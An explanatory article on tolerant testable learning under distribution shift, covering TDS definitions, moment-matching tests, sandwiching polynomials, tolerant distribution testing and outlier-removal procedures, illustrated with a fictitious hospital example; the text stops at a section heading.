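# Tolerant testable learning: accepting test sets that differ slightly from the training data

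## What does it mean for a learner to tolerate a small shift?

In tolerant testable learning, a topic in computational learning theory, an algorithm called the learner receives labeled training data and a set of unlabeled test inputs. It then either rejects the test set or outputs a classifier with a guaranteed bound on its error for that set. A tolerant learner also may not reject a test set merely because its inputs differ slightly from the training inputs.

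Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) introduced the underlying learning model in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, but did not require the learner to accept test sets that differ slightly from the training data. They motivate the model with examples from medicine, where several studies found that models trained to detect skin cancer or pneumonia generalize poorly, often because the data changed between training and use.

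In the running example, a hospital trains a classifier on patient records, each holding d measurements. After rescaling, the training records follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so the measurements are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Each training record is labeled +1 if the patient has the disease and −1 otherwise. The hospital later wants to use the classifier on new patients, whose records are unlabeled. Of these patients, 98% come from the same population as the training records and 2% come from elsewhere. The hospital is fictitious, and the calculations about it are not taken from a published source.

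The marginal is the distribution of the inputs without their labels. D is the training marginal and D' is the test marginal. In the hospital example, D is the standard Gaussian and D' = 0.98·D + 0.02·E, where E is the distribution of patients from elsewhere. The change from D to D' is a covariate shift.

### Why no method works for every test set

A halfspace is a classifier that labels points by which side of a hyperplane they lie on. It has the form f(x) = sign(w·x − τ), where w is a vector of length 1 and τ is a threshold. The label is +1 when w·x ≥ τ and −1 otherwise. For the hospital, w·x is a risk score and τ is the cut-off. If there are two measurements and the rule uses w = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 1, a patient with values (1, 1) scores 1.4 and is labeled +1, while a patient with values (1, 0) scores 0.6 and is labeled −1. Scores in the training population also follow a standard Gaussian,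 so this rule flags about 16% of those patients.

Even for such simple classifiers, no learner can guarantee low error on every test set. In an example adapted from Klivans and colleagues, two halfspaces depend only on the first measurement, f₁(x) = sign(x₁ − 10) and f₂(x) = sign(−x₁ − 10). A standard Gaussian measurement exceeds 10 in absolute value with a probability of about 10⁻²³, so both rules label every patient −1 in any training set of realistic size. Suppose that every test patient has x₁ = 11. They are all ill if f₁ is the true rule and all healthy if f₂ is. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it outputs the same classifier. The classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case it misclassifies at least half of the patients.

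*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) cites a general impossibility theorem from 2010 with the same conclusion. Several recent models avoid this result by letting the learner abstain, either on individual test points or, as here, on the whole test set.

### Realizable and agnostic labels

In the example above, the inputs changed, but the same halfspace produced all the training and test labels. This is the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, labels may be arbitrary. Even the best halfspace may misclassify some training patients, and the relation between measurements and disease may change between training and test.

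Some measure has to express how far the two sets of labels fit together, and the usual one is the joint error λ. For a class C of classifiers,

λ = min over f in C of [training error of f + test error of f].

Suppose a class contains three classifiers. The first has a training error of 1% and a test error of 8%, the second has 3% and 3%, and the third has 9% and 1%. The sums are 9%, 6% and 10%, so λ = 6%, although the first classifier has the lowest training error. In the realizable setting, λ = 0. In the hospital example, suppose one halfspace labels every local patient correctly but disagrees with the labels of a quarter of the patients from elsewhere, whose clinic diagnoses by a different standard. Its training error is 0 and its test error is 0.25 × 2% = 0.5%, so λ is at most 0.5%.

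Klivans and colleagues prove that every guarantee must depend on λ if the class contains the negation of each of its members. Let D' equal D, and let some f in the class produce the training labels. In the first case, f also produces the test labels, so λ = 0 and an accepting learner must output something close to f. In the second case, every test label is reversed, so each classifier is wrong about each point either in training or in test, and λ = 1. The learner cannot distinguish the two cases because it sees no test labels, so in the second case it also outputs something close to f, which is wrong about almost every test point. The construction is contrived, as Klivans and colleagues say, but it rules out any guarantee that grows much more slowly than λ.

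The guarantee includes λ, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out cannot generally be estimated without test labels. He also shows that a common form of the guarantee, λ + opt + ε, is loose even without any shift. Here opt is the smallest training error in the class, and ε is a margin that the user chooses. If the training and test distributions are the same, λ is twice opt, and the bound becomes 3·opt + ε. For example, if the best halfspace misclassifies 2% of patients, the bound is 6% + ε, compared with 2% + ε in ordinary agnostic learning.

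### Total variation distance

To say that a shift is small, one needs a distance between D and D'. Goel and colleagues use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set:

d_TV(D, D') = sup over sets A of |D(A) − D'(A)|.

Suppose there are only three types of patient, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% in training and 48%, 30% and 22% in test. The shares of the first and third types each differ by 0.02, and no set of types differs by more, so the distance is 0.02.

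In the hospital example, D'(A) − D(A) = 0.02·(E(A) − D(A)) for every set A, so the distance between D and D' is 0.02 times the distance between D and E. It is therefore at most 0.02, wherever the outsiders come from. If the outsiders form a cluster far from all local patients, the distance between D and D' is almost exactly 0.02. If their measurements are also Gaussian, with one measurement higher by 1 on average, the distance between D and E is about 0.38, so the distance between D and D' is below 0.008.

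The total variation distance between the training distribution D and the test distribution D' bounds how much a shift in the inputs can raise a classifier's error. Let f be the true rule and h the learner's classifier. The probability of any set changes by at most d_TV(D, D'), and this includes the set of points where h and f disagree. If the distance is 0.02 and h errs on 1% of training patients, it errs on at most 3% of the hospital's new patients. This holds in the realizable setting. When the labels change as well, the bound also depends on λ.

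A learner would need no test if the distance between the training and test distributions were known to be small. But the distance is not known, and Goel and colleagues note that existing algorithms for deciding whether two distributions over d-dimensional space are close need a number of samples and a running time exponential in d.

### The original definition

Testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, avoids that cost by testing only what matters for the classifier. In the definition of Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, the user fixes a class C, a training marginal D, a margin ε and a failure probability δ. The learner receives enough labeled examples whose inputs follow D and enough unlabeled inputs from an arbitrary D'. It either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier h, under two conditions:

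1. Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, then the test error of h is at most ψ(λ) + ε. Here ψ is a function that belongs to the particular learner, for example a constant times λ. In the realizable setting the bound is simply ε.
2. Completeness: if D' = D, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Soundness and completeness are useful only together, because an algorithm that always rejects is sound and one that always accepts is complete. To satisfy both, the learner must find evidence in the unlabeled test inputs that its classifier will work on them.

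The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of the two samples, not over individual patients. In ordinary learning, one can lower δ by training several classifiers and keeping the one that does best on fresh labeled data. A TDS learner can't do this because it has no labeled test data, so Klivans and colleagues give a separate procedure for lowering δ.

The definition doesn't limit running time, which makes it much easier to satisfy. Older distances from the theory of domain adaptation, which also studies training on one distribution and testing on another, already yield a TDS learner with error 2λ + ε from a moderate number of samples. But according to Klivans and colleagues, all known algorithms for computing those distances take exponential time, even for halfspaces. Research on TDS learning aims to meet both conditions efficiently.

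Completeness in this form is a weak requirement because it applies only when D' and D are identical. If one patient in a thousand comes from a different population, the learner is allowed to reject the whole test set and make no predictions for the other 999. The first efficient methods, which compare averages of low-degree monomials in the two samples, can reject even when the shift is very small.

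### The tolerant definition

Goel and colleagues keep soundness and strengthen completeness. Their definition has three parameters: the error γ, the tolerance θ and the failure probability δ. The training inputs again follow D, and D' is again arbitrary. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following hold:

1. Soundness: if the learner accepts, the test error of its classifier is at most γ.
2. Completeness: if d_TV(D, D') ≤ θ, the learner accepts.

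When θ = 0, the second condition reduces to the original one. The error γ is in general a function of λ. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition and adds that the learner need not know γ. It also requires each condition to hold separately with probability at least 1 − δ, which changes little because both then hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

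The two definitions differ only for small, nonzero shifts:

| Test marginal D' | Original TDS learner | Tolerant TDS learner |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to D | must accept | must accept |
| Different from D, distance at most θ | may reject | must accept |
| Distance above θ, classifier's error within the bound | may accept or reject | may accept or reject |
| Distance above θ, classifier's error beyond the bound | must reject | must reject |

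A tolerant learner must accept when the shift is within θ, and once it accepts, soundness applies. The bound γ must therefore be large enough for every D' within distance θ of D, including those that put the whole shift where the classifier is wrong. This is why tolerance lowers the accuracy the learner can guarantee. The problem remains nontrivial even when γ is high, because the learner must still reject a test set like the one in which every patient has x₁ = 11, without knowing the distance between D and D'.

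Suppose the hospital has a tolerant learner with θ = 0.02, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Whoever the outsiders are, the learner accepts the new patients with probability at least 99%, and its classifier then errs on at most 5% of them. That 5% is an average over all patients, and the outsiders make up 2% of the total, so the classifier may misdiagnose every outsider and still stay within the bound. Goel and colleagues also warn that rejecting a distribution that overlaps heavily with a minority group can produce unfair or biased predictions, and the definition doesn't prevent this either.

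### What the definition leaves free

Completeness requires a tolerant learner to accept when the distance is at most θ, but it requires nothing when the distance is larger. The learner does not estimate distance, and it may accept a distant D' whenever its classifier does well there.

Suppose a second clinic sees only the half of the training population with w·x ≥ 0. The set w·x < 0 has probability 1/2 under D and 0 under D', so the total variation distance is 1/2, twenty-five times the tolerance of 0.02. But no set is more than twice as likely under D' as under D. In the realizable setting, a classifier with a training error of 1% therefore has a test error of at most 2% at this clinic, and a learner with γ = 0.05 can safely accept. So acceptance is not evidence that D' is close to D. Rejection does give information about distance, because the learner rejects with probability at most δ when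 the distance is at most θ, but the classifier might still have worked.

The choice of total variation distance is open to question because it counts every change in the inputs, including changes on which all plausible classifiers agree. This objection motivates later work on localized discrepancy, a distance that counts only changes in how much those classifiers disagree.

The tolerance θ applies only to the test data. The definition assumes that the training marginal is exactly D, for example exactly Gaussian. If the 2% of outsiders were in the hospital's training records instead, neither soundness nor completeness would be guaranteed, and the learner would not be required to detect the problem. Klivans and colleagues suggest adding a test of the training marginal with tools from a related model, testable learning, but leave formally combining the two models to future work.

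Efficient learning looks hopeless without an assumption about the training marginal. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a TDS learner for halfspaces that works for every training marginal would be as hard to build as one for DNF formulas, a long-standing open problem that most researchers in the field believe to be intractable. The result is for the original definition, but it also applies to tolerant learners, because a tolerant learner must accept when D' = D and is therefore a TDS learner with the same error bound.

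## Why do simple tests reject test sets that barely differ?

The first efficient TDS learners use a method called moment matching. They take monomials, which are products of a few measurements, such as x₁, x₁x₂ or x₁²x₃, and average each one over the test inputs. They then check that each average, called a moment, is close to its value under the training marginal D. This method gives sound learners for many classes of classifiers, but they have almost no tolerance for small shifts.

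### Sandwiching polynomials

Moment matching works for classifiers that low-degree polynomials can approximate in a particular way. For a classifier f, Klivans and colleagues require two polynomials of degree at most k, p_down and p_up, with two properties:

1. p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x.
2. The mean of (p_up(x) − p_down(x))² under D is at most ε.

These are L2-sandwiching polynomials for f. L1-sandwiching polynomials also satisfy the first condition, but they only need the mean of the gap p_up(x) − p_down(x) to be at most ε, rather than the mean of its square. The sandwiching degree of a class is the smallest k that works for all its members.

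For example, suppose each patient record consists of d yes/no findings coded as +1 and −1, and under D the findings are independent and equally likely to be either, so D is the uniform distribution on the hypercube {±1}^d. A classifier f labels a patient +1 if the first 30 findings are all +1, and −1 otherwise. A polynomial equal to f needs degree 30, but a good sandwich needs only degree 10. Let q(x) be the product of (1 + xᵢ)/2 over the first ten findings, which equals 1 if all ten are +1 and 0 otherwise. Take p_down = −1 and p_up = −1 + 2q. If f(x) = +1, then q(x) = 1 and p_up(x) = 1. Otherwise f(x) = −1, and p_up(x) is at least −1, so f always lies between the two polynomials. The gap between them is 2 with probability 1/1,024 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is about 0.002 and its mean square about 0.004.

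The two measures are close here because the gap is never large. If a gap were 100 with probability 1/10,000 and 0 otherwise, its mean would be 0.01 but its mean square would be 1. L2 sandwiching is therefore stricter than L1 sandwiching. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) explains that L1 sandwiching is the usual way to get efficient algorithms in testable learning, the related model that tests the training data.

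### From a small training error to a small test error

The moment-matching learner of Klivans and colleagues takes a degree k and a bound B on the size of the polynomials' coefficients. It sets ε' = ε/100 and proceeds as follows:

1. It averages every monomial of degree at most 2k over the test inputs and rejects if any average differs from the average under D by more than Δ = ε'/(B²d^(4k)).
2. Otherwise it fits a polynomial p̂ of degree at most k, with coefficients of size at most B, to the training labels by least squares.
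3. It accepts and outputs the classifier h(x) = sign(p̂(x)).

The learner never sees a test label, so the proof of soundness has to connect the test inputs to the training data through the averages alone. The connection is a transfer lemma. Let p₁ and p₂ be two polynomials of degree at most k with coefficients of size at most B. The squared difference (p₁ − p₂)² is again a polynomial, of degree at most 2k. It has at most d^(2k) terms, and each coefficient is at most B²d^(2k). If the average of every monomial changes by at most Δ between D and the test set, the mean of (p₁ − p₂)² changes by at most

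d^(2k) · B²d^(2k) · Δ = B²d^(4k)Δ = ε'.

So two low-degree polynomials that are close under D are also close on the test set. In the realizable setting, where some function f in the class produces all the labels, the rest of the proof has four steps. The notation ‖g‖ means the root mean square of a function g, either under D or over the test inputs.

1. If h misclassifies a test input x, then f(x) is ±1 and p̂(x) is zero or has the opposite sign, so they differ by at least 1. The share of misclassified test inputs is therefore at most ‖f − p̂‖² on the test set.
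2. Since f lies between p_down and p_up, ‖f − p̂‖ ≤ ‖p_up − p_down‖ + ‖p_down − p̂‖ on the test set. The right-hand side contains only polynomials.
3. By the transfer lemma, each of these two terms exceeds its value under D by at most √ε'.
4. Under D, the first term is at most √ε' because the polynomials sandwich f. The second is at most ‖p_down − f‖ + ‖f − p̂‖, which is at most √ε' + 4√ε'. The least-squares fit could have chosen p_down, so p̂ cannot fit the training labels much worse than p_down does. The factor 4 also covers sampling error and inexact optimization.

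The total is 8√ε', and its square is 64ε' = 0.64ε. Going from the test sample to the distribution D' adds another ε', so the test error is at most 0.65ε. In the agnostic setting, the same method gives a bound of 32λ + ε, where λ is the joint error.

The proof uses L2 sandwiching because the squared difference of two polynomials is a polynomial, unlike their absolute difference. With L1 sandwiching, matching moments would still imply that some low-degree polynomial has low error on the test inputs, but the learner could not tell which one without test labels. In 2024, Chandrasekaran and co-authors proved that L1 sandwiching is nevertheless enough for TDS learning in the original sense. Their result does not extend to tolerant learning, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved the corresponding result for that setting in 2026.

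### One record in a thousand

The learner is complete in the original sense because, if D' = D, the test averages approach the averages under D as the sample grows, and the learner accepts. This argument no longer applies if D' differs from D even slightly.

Let D be the standard Gaussian distribution on the real line, and let D' be the result of moving 0.001 of the probability mass to the point x = 100. One patient in a thousand might have such a value because someone misplaced a decimal point. The total variation distance is 0.001. The average of x² is 1 under D, and under D' it is

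0.999 · 1 + 0.001 · 100² = 10.999.

The average of x⁴ rises from 3 to about 100,003. The moment test rejects the test set, although the moved records can raise any classifier's error by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. Moving a share η of the mass to a point R changes the average of x² by η(R² − 1), so for any η above zero and any threshold, a large enough R makes the test reject. With Gaussian training data, the moment test therefore has no tolerance in total variation distance.

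On the hypercube the test does have some tolerance, because every monomial is +1 or −1 there and a shift of θ changes its average by at most 2θ. Apart from sampling error, the learner accepts every D' within distance Δ/2 of D. But Δ is tiny. With only 10 findings per patient, degree k = 2, coefficients of size at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is

Δ = 0.001/10⁸ = 10⁻¹¹.

If the records of more than 10⁻¹¹ of the patients, one in a hundred billion, change to all findings positive, the average of x₁ alone exceeds the threshold. With 100 findings, the threshold is 10⁻¹⁹. The threshold also determines how much data the test needs. An average of m values of ±1 fluctuates by about 1/√m, so the hospital would need about 10²² test records to measure averages to within 10⁻¹¹. Nobody would run the test with these settings. A more careful proof could improve the constants, but the dependence on d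 and k would remain.

Goel and colleagues note that, in general, the moment test can reject distributions within distance ε/d^O(k) of D. The coefficients of the sandwiching polynomials make the threshold smaller still, because Δ is inversely proportional to B², where B is the bound on those coefficients. For Gaussian and uniform training marginals, the available bound is B = d^O(k). Δ depends on B because the test checks monomials one at a time. According to *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025), all earlier proofs in testable learning based on sandwiching needed a bound on the coefficients. Its own method repeatedly filters the data instead of matching moments, and needs no such bound.

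### Why a looser threshold is unsound

On the hypercube, a shift of θ moves each average by at most 2θ, so raising the threshold from Δ to Δ + 2θ would make the learner tolerant. But the transfer lemma would then bound the change in the mean square only by B²d^(4k)(Δ + 2θ). With θ = 0.02 and the 10 findings from before, this bound is about 4 million, which is too large to be useful.

The bound may be pessimistic, so it is worth checking whether the looser test really fails. It does, as the following construction shows, which is not taken from a published source. A hospital records d = 100,000 genetic markers for each patient, coded as +1 and −1. Under D the markers are independent and equally likely to be either, so the average of every non-constant monomial is 0. (Since xᵢ² = 1, only products of different markers matter.) Consider two test populations:

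- **Population A.** 99.9% of the patients come from D. In 0.05% of patients all markers are +1, and in another 0.05% all are −1.
- **Population B.** The patients form two groups of equal size. In one group, each marker is +1 with probability 51.58%, independently of the others. In the other group, this probability is 48.42%.

Population A is at distance 0.001 from D, so a learner with tolerance θ = 0.001 must accept it. The average of a product of two different markers is 0.001 in both populations. For a product of four different markers, the average is 0.001 in population A and 0.000001 in population B. For an odd number of markers, it is 0 in both. Population B is therefore at least as close to D as population A is on every monomial. A test that limits how far each average can be from 0 will accept population B if it accepts population A.

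Accepting population B is a mistake. Let a patient's score be the sum of the markers divided by √d, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under D. Suppose the true rule is one of two halfspaces: f₁, which labels a patient +1 if the score is at least 10 and −1 otherwise, or f₂, which labels every patient −1. Under D, a score of 10 or more has a probability below 10⁻²¹, so the training data look the same for both rules. In the first group of population B, the mean score is 10, so about half of that group, or a quarter of all patients, reach the cut-off. Because the two rules disagree on this quarter, any classifier's error rates under the two rules add up to at least 25%, so at least one of them is 12.5% or more. In this example, no test of separate averages with a tolerance of 0.001 can guarantee an error below 12.5%.

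Each average deviates by only 0.001, but the squared score adds up the deviations of about 5 billion pairs of markers, so its mean rises from 1 under D to about 101 in both populations. In population A, a thousandth of the patients account for nearly all of the increase, and without them the mean falls back to 1. No small group accounts for the increase in population B. Outlier removal, which Goel and colleagues use instead of moment matching, exploits this difference.

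### Estimating the distance itself

Another approach would be to ignore moments, estimate the total variation distance between D and D', and accept if it is small. This is a problem in distribution testing. In its basic form, a tester knows a distribution q over n possible values, receives samples from an unknown distribution p, and must accept if p = q and reject if p is far from q. In the tolerant version, which Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld introduced in 2006, the tester must accept if the distance between p and q is at most ε₁ and reject if it is at least ε₂.

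Tolerance is expensive here too. For a constant ε₂, about √n samples are enough if the tester only has to accept p = q. If it has to accept everything up to ε₁ = ε₂/2, it needs about n/log n samples, as Valiant and Valiant proved in work published from 2010 on. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, determined the cost between these two cases. Up to constants and one factor of log n, the number of samples is

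√n/ε₂² + (n/log n) · max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²}.

The distances in this formula are sums of absolute differences between probabilities, which are twice the total variation distance. The second term is zero when ε₁ = 0. The number of samples also stays at the order of √n/ε₂² for very small tolerances, up to ε₁ = min(1/√n, ε₂/n^(1/4)). Beyond that, the second term dominates and grows almost in proportion to n.

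For records with d yes/no findings, n = 2^d. Suppose the hospital wants to accept every test population within total variation distance 0.02 of D and reject every population at distance 0.04 or more, so that ε₁ = 0.04 and ε₂ = 0.08. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives these numbers of test records:

| Findings per patient | Without tolerance | With tolerance 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 11,000 |
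| 20 | 160,000 | 3 million |
| 40 | 160 million | 1.5 trillion |
| 100 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10²⁹ |

Both columns grow exponentially with the number of findings. The reason already appears without tolerance. Let D be uniform over all 2^d possible records and D' uniform over a randomly chosen half of them, so their distance is 1/2. A sample looks the same in both cases until a record repeats, which takes about 2^(d/2) records. Real-valued measurements are at least as hard to test, because splitting each one at its median already gives 2^d equally likely cells. Goel and colleagues point out this exponential growth in existing tolerant testers and write it as 2^Ω(d), meaning at least 2^(cd) for some constant c > 0.

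Even an exact estimate of the distance could lead to a needless rejection. The randomly chosen half of the records is at distance 1/2 from D, but a classifier's error on it is at most twice its error on D, as with the clinic that sees only half of the training population.

### Measuring one fixed region

The moment test is intolerant because it averages functions with a large range. If a function takes values between 0 and M, a shift of θ in total variation distance changes its average by at most Mθ. No such M exists for x² under a Gaussian distribution, and M is 100,000 for the squared score of the 100,000 markers. But a function that is 1 inside a region and 0 outside has M = 1, and its average is the region's probability. The shift therefore changes this probability by at most θ, wherever the moved records go.

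Klivans and colleagues have a learner of this kind for halfspaces through the origin, f(x) = sign(w·x), with Gaussian training data and realizable labels. It works in three steps:

1. It finds the vector ŵ of length 1 that fits the training labels best. With enough training data, ŵ is within ε' = ε^(3/2)/(10√d) of the true vector w.
2. It considers all vectors of length 1 within ε' of ŵ. If two of them give a test input different labels, that input lies in the disagreement region.
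3. It rejects if more than 3ε/4 of the test inputs lie in this region, and otherwise outputs sign(ŵ·x).

Soundness follows because w and ŵ are both among the vectors considered, so they give the same label outside the region and the classifier can err only inside it. Completeness requires the region to have small probability under D. An input x can lie in the region only if |ŵ·x| ≤ ε'‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x, so the region is contained in a thin wedge around the boundary of the halfspace. Klivans and colleagues show that the region's Gaussian probability is at most ε/2. The remaining ε/4 allows for sampling error.

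With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ε' is about 0.0003. A typical patient record has length 10, so the region contains typical records whose score ŵ·x is within about 0.003 of zero. About 0.25% of the training population lies in this region. If 2% of the test patients come from elsewhere, at most 2.25% of all test patients lie in the region, whatever the outsiders' measurements are. This is below the 7.5% threshold, so the learner accepts without modification.

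Raising the threshold by θ is enough to handle larger shifts. The disagreement region depends only on the training data, so it is fixed before the test inputs arrive, and its probability under D' is at most ε/2 + θ. A learner with threshold 3ε/4 + θ therefore accepts every D' within distance θ of D, and its test error when it accepts is at most ε + θ. With θ = 0.1 in the example, the threshold becomes 17.5% and the guaranteed error rises from 10% to 20%. The same change would be useless for the moment test, because a deviation of θ in each average barely constrains the error. Here the measured quantity itself bounds the error, so raising the threshold by θ raises the error bound by the same amount.

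Goel and colleagues prove a general version. They start with a learner that may abstain on individual test points, answers wrongly on at most a fraction γ of the test points, and abstains on at most a fraction η of points from D. To turn it into a tolerant TDS learner, they estimate the fraction of test inputs on which it abstains and reject the whole set if that fraction is noticeably above η + θ. This guarantees an error of at most γ + η + θ + ε.

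The disagreement region is useful only if the training data determine the classifier almost completely. For halfspaces with an arbitrary threshold, they may not. Take d = 100 measurements and halfspaces sign(w·x − 10) with unknown w. Each halfspace labels almost all Gaussian records −1, so even an enormous training set contains no information about w. For any record of length greater than 10, the halfspace whose w points toward the record labels it +1, and others label it −1. Nearly half of all Gaussian records are that long, so the disagreement region has probability almost 1/2 under D, and the test would reject even test sets drawn from D. Klivans and colleagues show that shrinking the region in such cases requires a number of training records exponential in d.

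Their learner for general halfspaces therefore distinguishes two cases. If both labels occur often enough in the training data, it estimates w and the threshold and measures a disagreement region. If almost all labels are the same, it outputs that label for every patient and uses moments of degree up to about log(1/ε) to check that few test records lie far out in any direction. In the second case, one misplaced decimal point per thousand records is again enough to make the test reject, so Goel and colleagues had to replace this part of the method to make it tolerant.

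## How does outlier removal separate harmless from harmful shift?

Goel and colleagues discard the few records with misplaced decimal points instead of rejecting the whole test set. Their outlier-removal procedure compares the test inputs with inputs from D and removes those in regions that hold far more test points than expected under D. If it removes few points, the learner can still certify its classifier on the whole test set, but if it removes many, the learner can justifiably reject the set.

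Moment matching is stricter than soundness requires. The soundness proof uses it only to show that a low-degree polynomial with a small mean square under D also has a small mean square on the test inputs, so the mean square may grow by a constant factor. The kept test points are spectrally bounded if, for every polynomial of degree at most k, the mean square on those points is at most a constant times the mean square under D. If the constant is 200 and the learner needs sandwiching polynomials whose gap has a mean square of 0.01 on the test inputs, it can use polynomials whose gap has a mean square of 0.00005 under D. A smaller gap requires a higher degree, so a larger constant mainly increases the running time.

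Spectral boundedness is also one-sided. A mean square may fall as far as it likes, whereas the moment test rejects deviations in both directions.

### The theorem

The procedure receives samples from D and D', a degree k, and three parameters α, ε and δ between 0 and 1. It outputs a selector g, a function that keeps a point x if g(x) = 1 and discards it if g(x) = 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selector has two properties:

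1. For every polynomial p of degree at most k, E_D'[p(x)²·g(x)] ≤ (200/α)·E_D[p(x)²].
2. P_D[g(x) = 0] ≤ α·d_TV(D, D') + ε/2.

The average on the left of the first inequality counts discarded points as zeros. The theorem holds for any D', but D must be "tame", a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. The running time is polynomial in (kd)^k/ε and log(1/δ), so for a fixed degree k it grows polynomially with the number of measurements d. The selector applies to new points as well as to the sample.

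The second property limits how much of D the selector discards, but a learner sees the points discarded from the test distribution D'. Any region's probability is at most d_TV(D, D') higher under D' than under D, so the selector discards at most (1 + α)·d_TV(D, D') + ε/2 of D'.

The parameter α trades the two properties against each other. The table shows both bounds for ε = 0.02.

| α | Growth of mean squares, at most | Share of D discarded at distance 0.02, at most | Share of D discarded at distance 1, at most |
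|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 times | 3% | no useful bound |
| 0.1 | 2,000 times | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 20,000 times | 1.02% | 2% |

With α = 1, the bound on D is useful only for small shifts, which is enough for tolerance. A small α keeps the bound useful even if D' has nothing in common with D, as PQ learning requires. In that setting, the classifier can abstain on individual points but must rarely abstain on points from D. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* makes a similar trade for heavily contaminated training data. Its procedure limits clean points to a share of the removed points proportional to 1/Q, where Q measures how heavy the contamination is. In exchange, the mean gap between the sandwiching polynomials has to be of order ε²/Q.

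### Tame distributions

A distribution D is k-tame if polynomials rarely take very large values under it. Precisely, for every polynomial p of degree at most k with a mean square of at most 1 under D, and for every B above e^(2k),

P_D[p(x)² > B] ≤ exp(−c·B^(1/(2k))),

where c is a positive constant. For k = 1 and p(x) = x₁, this means that a measurement exceeds t in absolute value with a probability of at most e^(−ct). An exponential tail satisfies this. A power law such as t^(−5) does not. Gaussian distributions, the uniform distribution on the hypercube and all log-concave distributions (those whose density has a concave logarithm) are k-tame for every k.

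The proof needs tameness only where the procedure estimates mean squares under D from a sample. If the tail were heavy, a few training records could dominate that estimate.

### The procedure

Let u(x) be the list of all monomials of degree at most k at the point x, and let t be their number. A polynomial is then p(x) = c·u(x) for a vector c of t coefficients. Its mean square under D is cᵀMc, where M is the moment matrix, the average of u(x)u(x)ᵀ under D. Given N training inputs and N test inputs, the procedure works as follows:

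1. Estimate M. Split the training inputs into √N blocks of √N inputs each and average u(x)u(x)ᵀ within each block. Choose a block whose matrix nearly agrees with those of at least 80% of the blocks. With high probability, this matrix M̂ gives the mean square of every polynomial to within 10%. From here on, a polynomial is normalized if cᵀM̂c ≤ 1.
2. Drop extreme points. Discard every test input x at which some normalized polynomial has p(x)² > B, where B = 4d^(3k)/ε.
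3. Find the worst polynomial, the normalized polynomial p* with the largest mean square on the remaining test inputs.
4. Stop if that mean square is at most 50/α, apart from a small allowance for sampling error.
5. Otherwise, choose the smallest threshold τ ≥ 0 that meets the following condition: the share of test inputs that remain and have p*(x)² > τ is at least 10/α times the share of training inputs with τ < p*(x)² ≤ B, again with an allowance for sampling error.
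6. Discard the remaining test inputs with p*(x)² > τ, and return to step 3.

All shares and mean squares of test inputs are computed by dividing by the full number N. The selector g stores M̂, B and the pair (p*, τ) from every round. It discards a new point if step 2 would discard it or if it exceeds any stored threshold τ.

Steps 2 and 3 appear to require a search through infinitely many polynomials, but linear algebra replaces the search. Write c = M̂^(−1/2)v. The polynomial is normalized exactly when v has length at most 1, and its mean square on the remaining test inputs is vᵀWv, where

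W = M̂^(−1/2) · A · M̂^(−1/2)

and A is the sum of u(x)u(x)ᵀ over the remaining test inputs, divided by N. The largest possible value is the largest eigenvalue of W, and the corresponding eigenvector gives p*. For a single point, the same calculation gives the largest squared value of any normalized polynomial as K(x) = u(x)ᵀM̂⁻¹u(x), so step 2 only has to compare K(x) with B. With 100 measurements and degree 2, there are 5,151 monomials, and W has that many rows and columns.

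### One misplaced decimal point

The following examples are not from a published source. They use α = 1, ε = 0.01, and samples large enough that sampling error is negligible.

Take the Gaussian example again, with 0.001 of the mass moved to x = 100, and use degree 2. The polynomials 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2 each have mean square 1 under D, and the product of any two of them has mean 0. This makes K(x) the sum of their squares:

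K(x) = 1 + x² + (x² − 1)²/2 = (x⁴ + 3)/2.

At x = 100 this is about 50 million, which is far above B = 400, so step 2 discards the moved mass immediately. It discards only about one in ten million points from D, those beyond about ±5.3.

With 100 measurements, B rises to 4 × 10¹⁴, and a record with x₁ = 100 and otherwise ordinary values survives step 2, but the loop removes it. The worst polynomial is almost exactly (x₁² − 1)/√2, which has mean square 1 under D and about 50,000 on the test inputs, far above the limit of 50. To choose τ, let q be the share of D on which the squared polynomial exceeds τ. The corresponding share of test inputs is 0.999q + 0.001, which reaches 10q when q falls to 0.001/9.001, or about 0.011%. The procedure therefore discards all records with x₁ beyond about ±3.9, including every misplaced record and one local patient in 9,000. No polynomial then has a larger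 mean square on the kept inputs than under D, so the loop stops after one round.

At degree 1, the procedure would keep the misplaced records because the mean square of x₁ is then about 11, below 50. Keeping them doesn't violate the first property, which allows mean squares to grow 200-fold.

The same rule separates the harmless population A from the harmful population B in the example with 100,000 genetic markers. The mean squared score is about 101 in both, so degree 1 is enough to start the loop. In population A, a thousandth of the patients cause nearly all of the increase. The calculation is the same as for the decimal point, and the procedure discards about 0.11% of the patients. In population B, nearly all scores lie near +10 or −10, so almost every patient exceeds any low threshold. The procedure can therefore set τ as low as a score of about ±1.6, where q has fallen to 10%, and it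 discards practically the whole population. A learner that decides by the discarded share will accept A and reject B.

### Why the two properties hold

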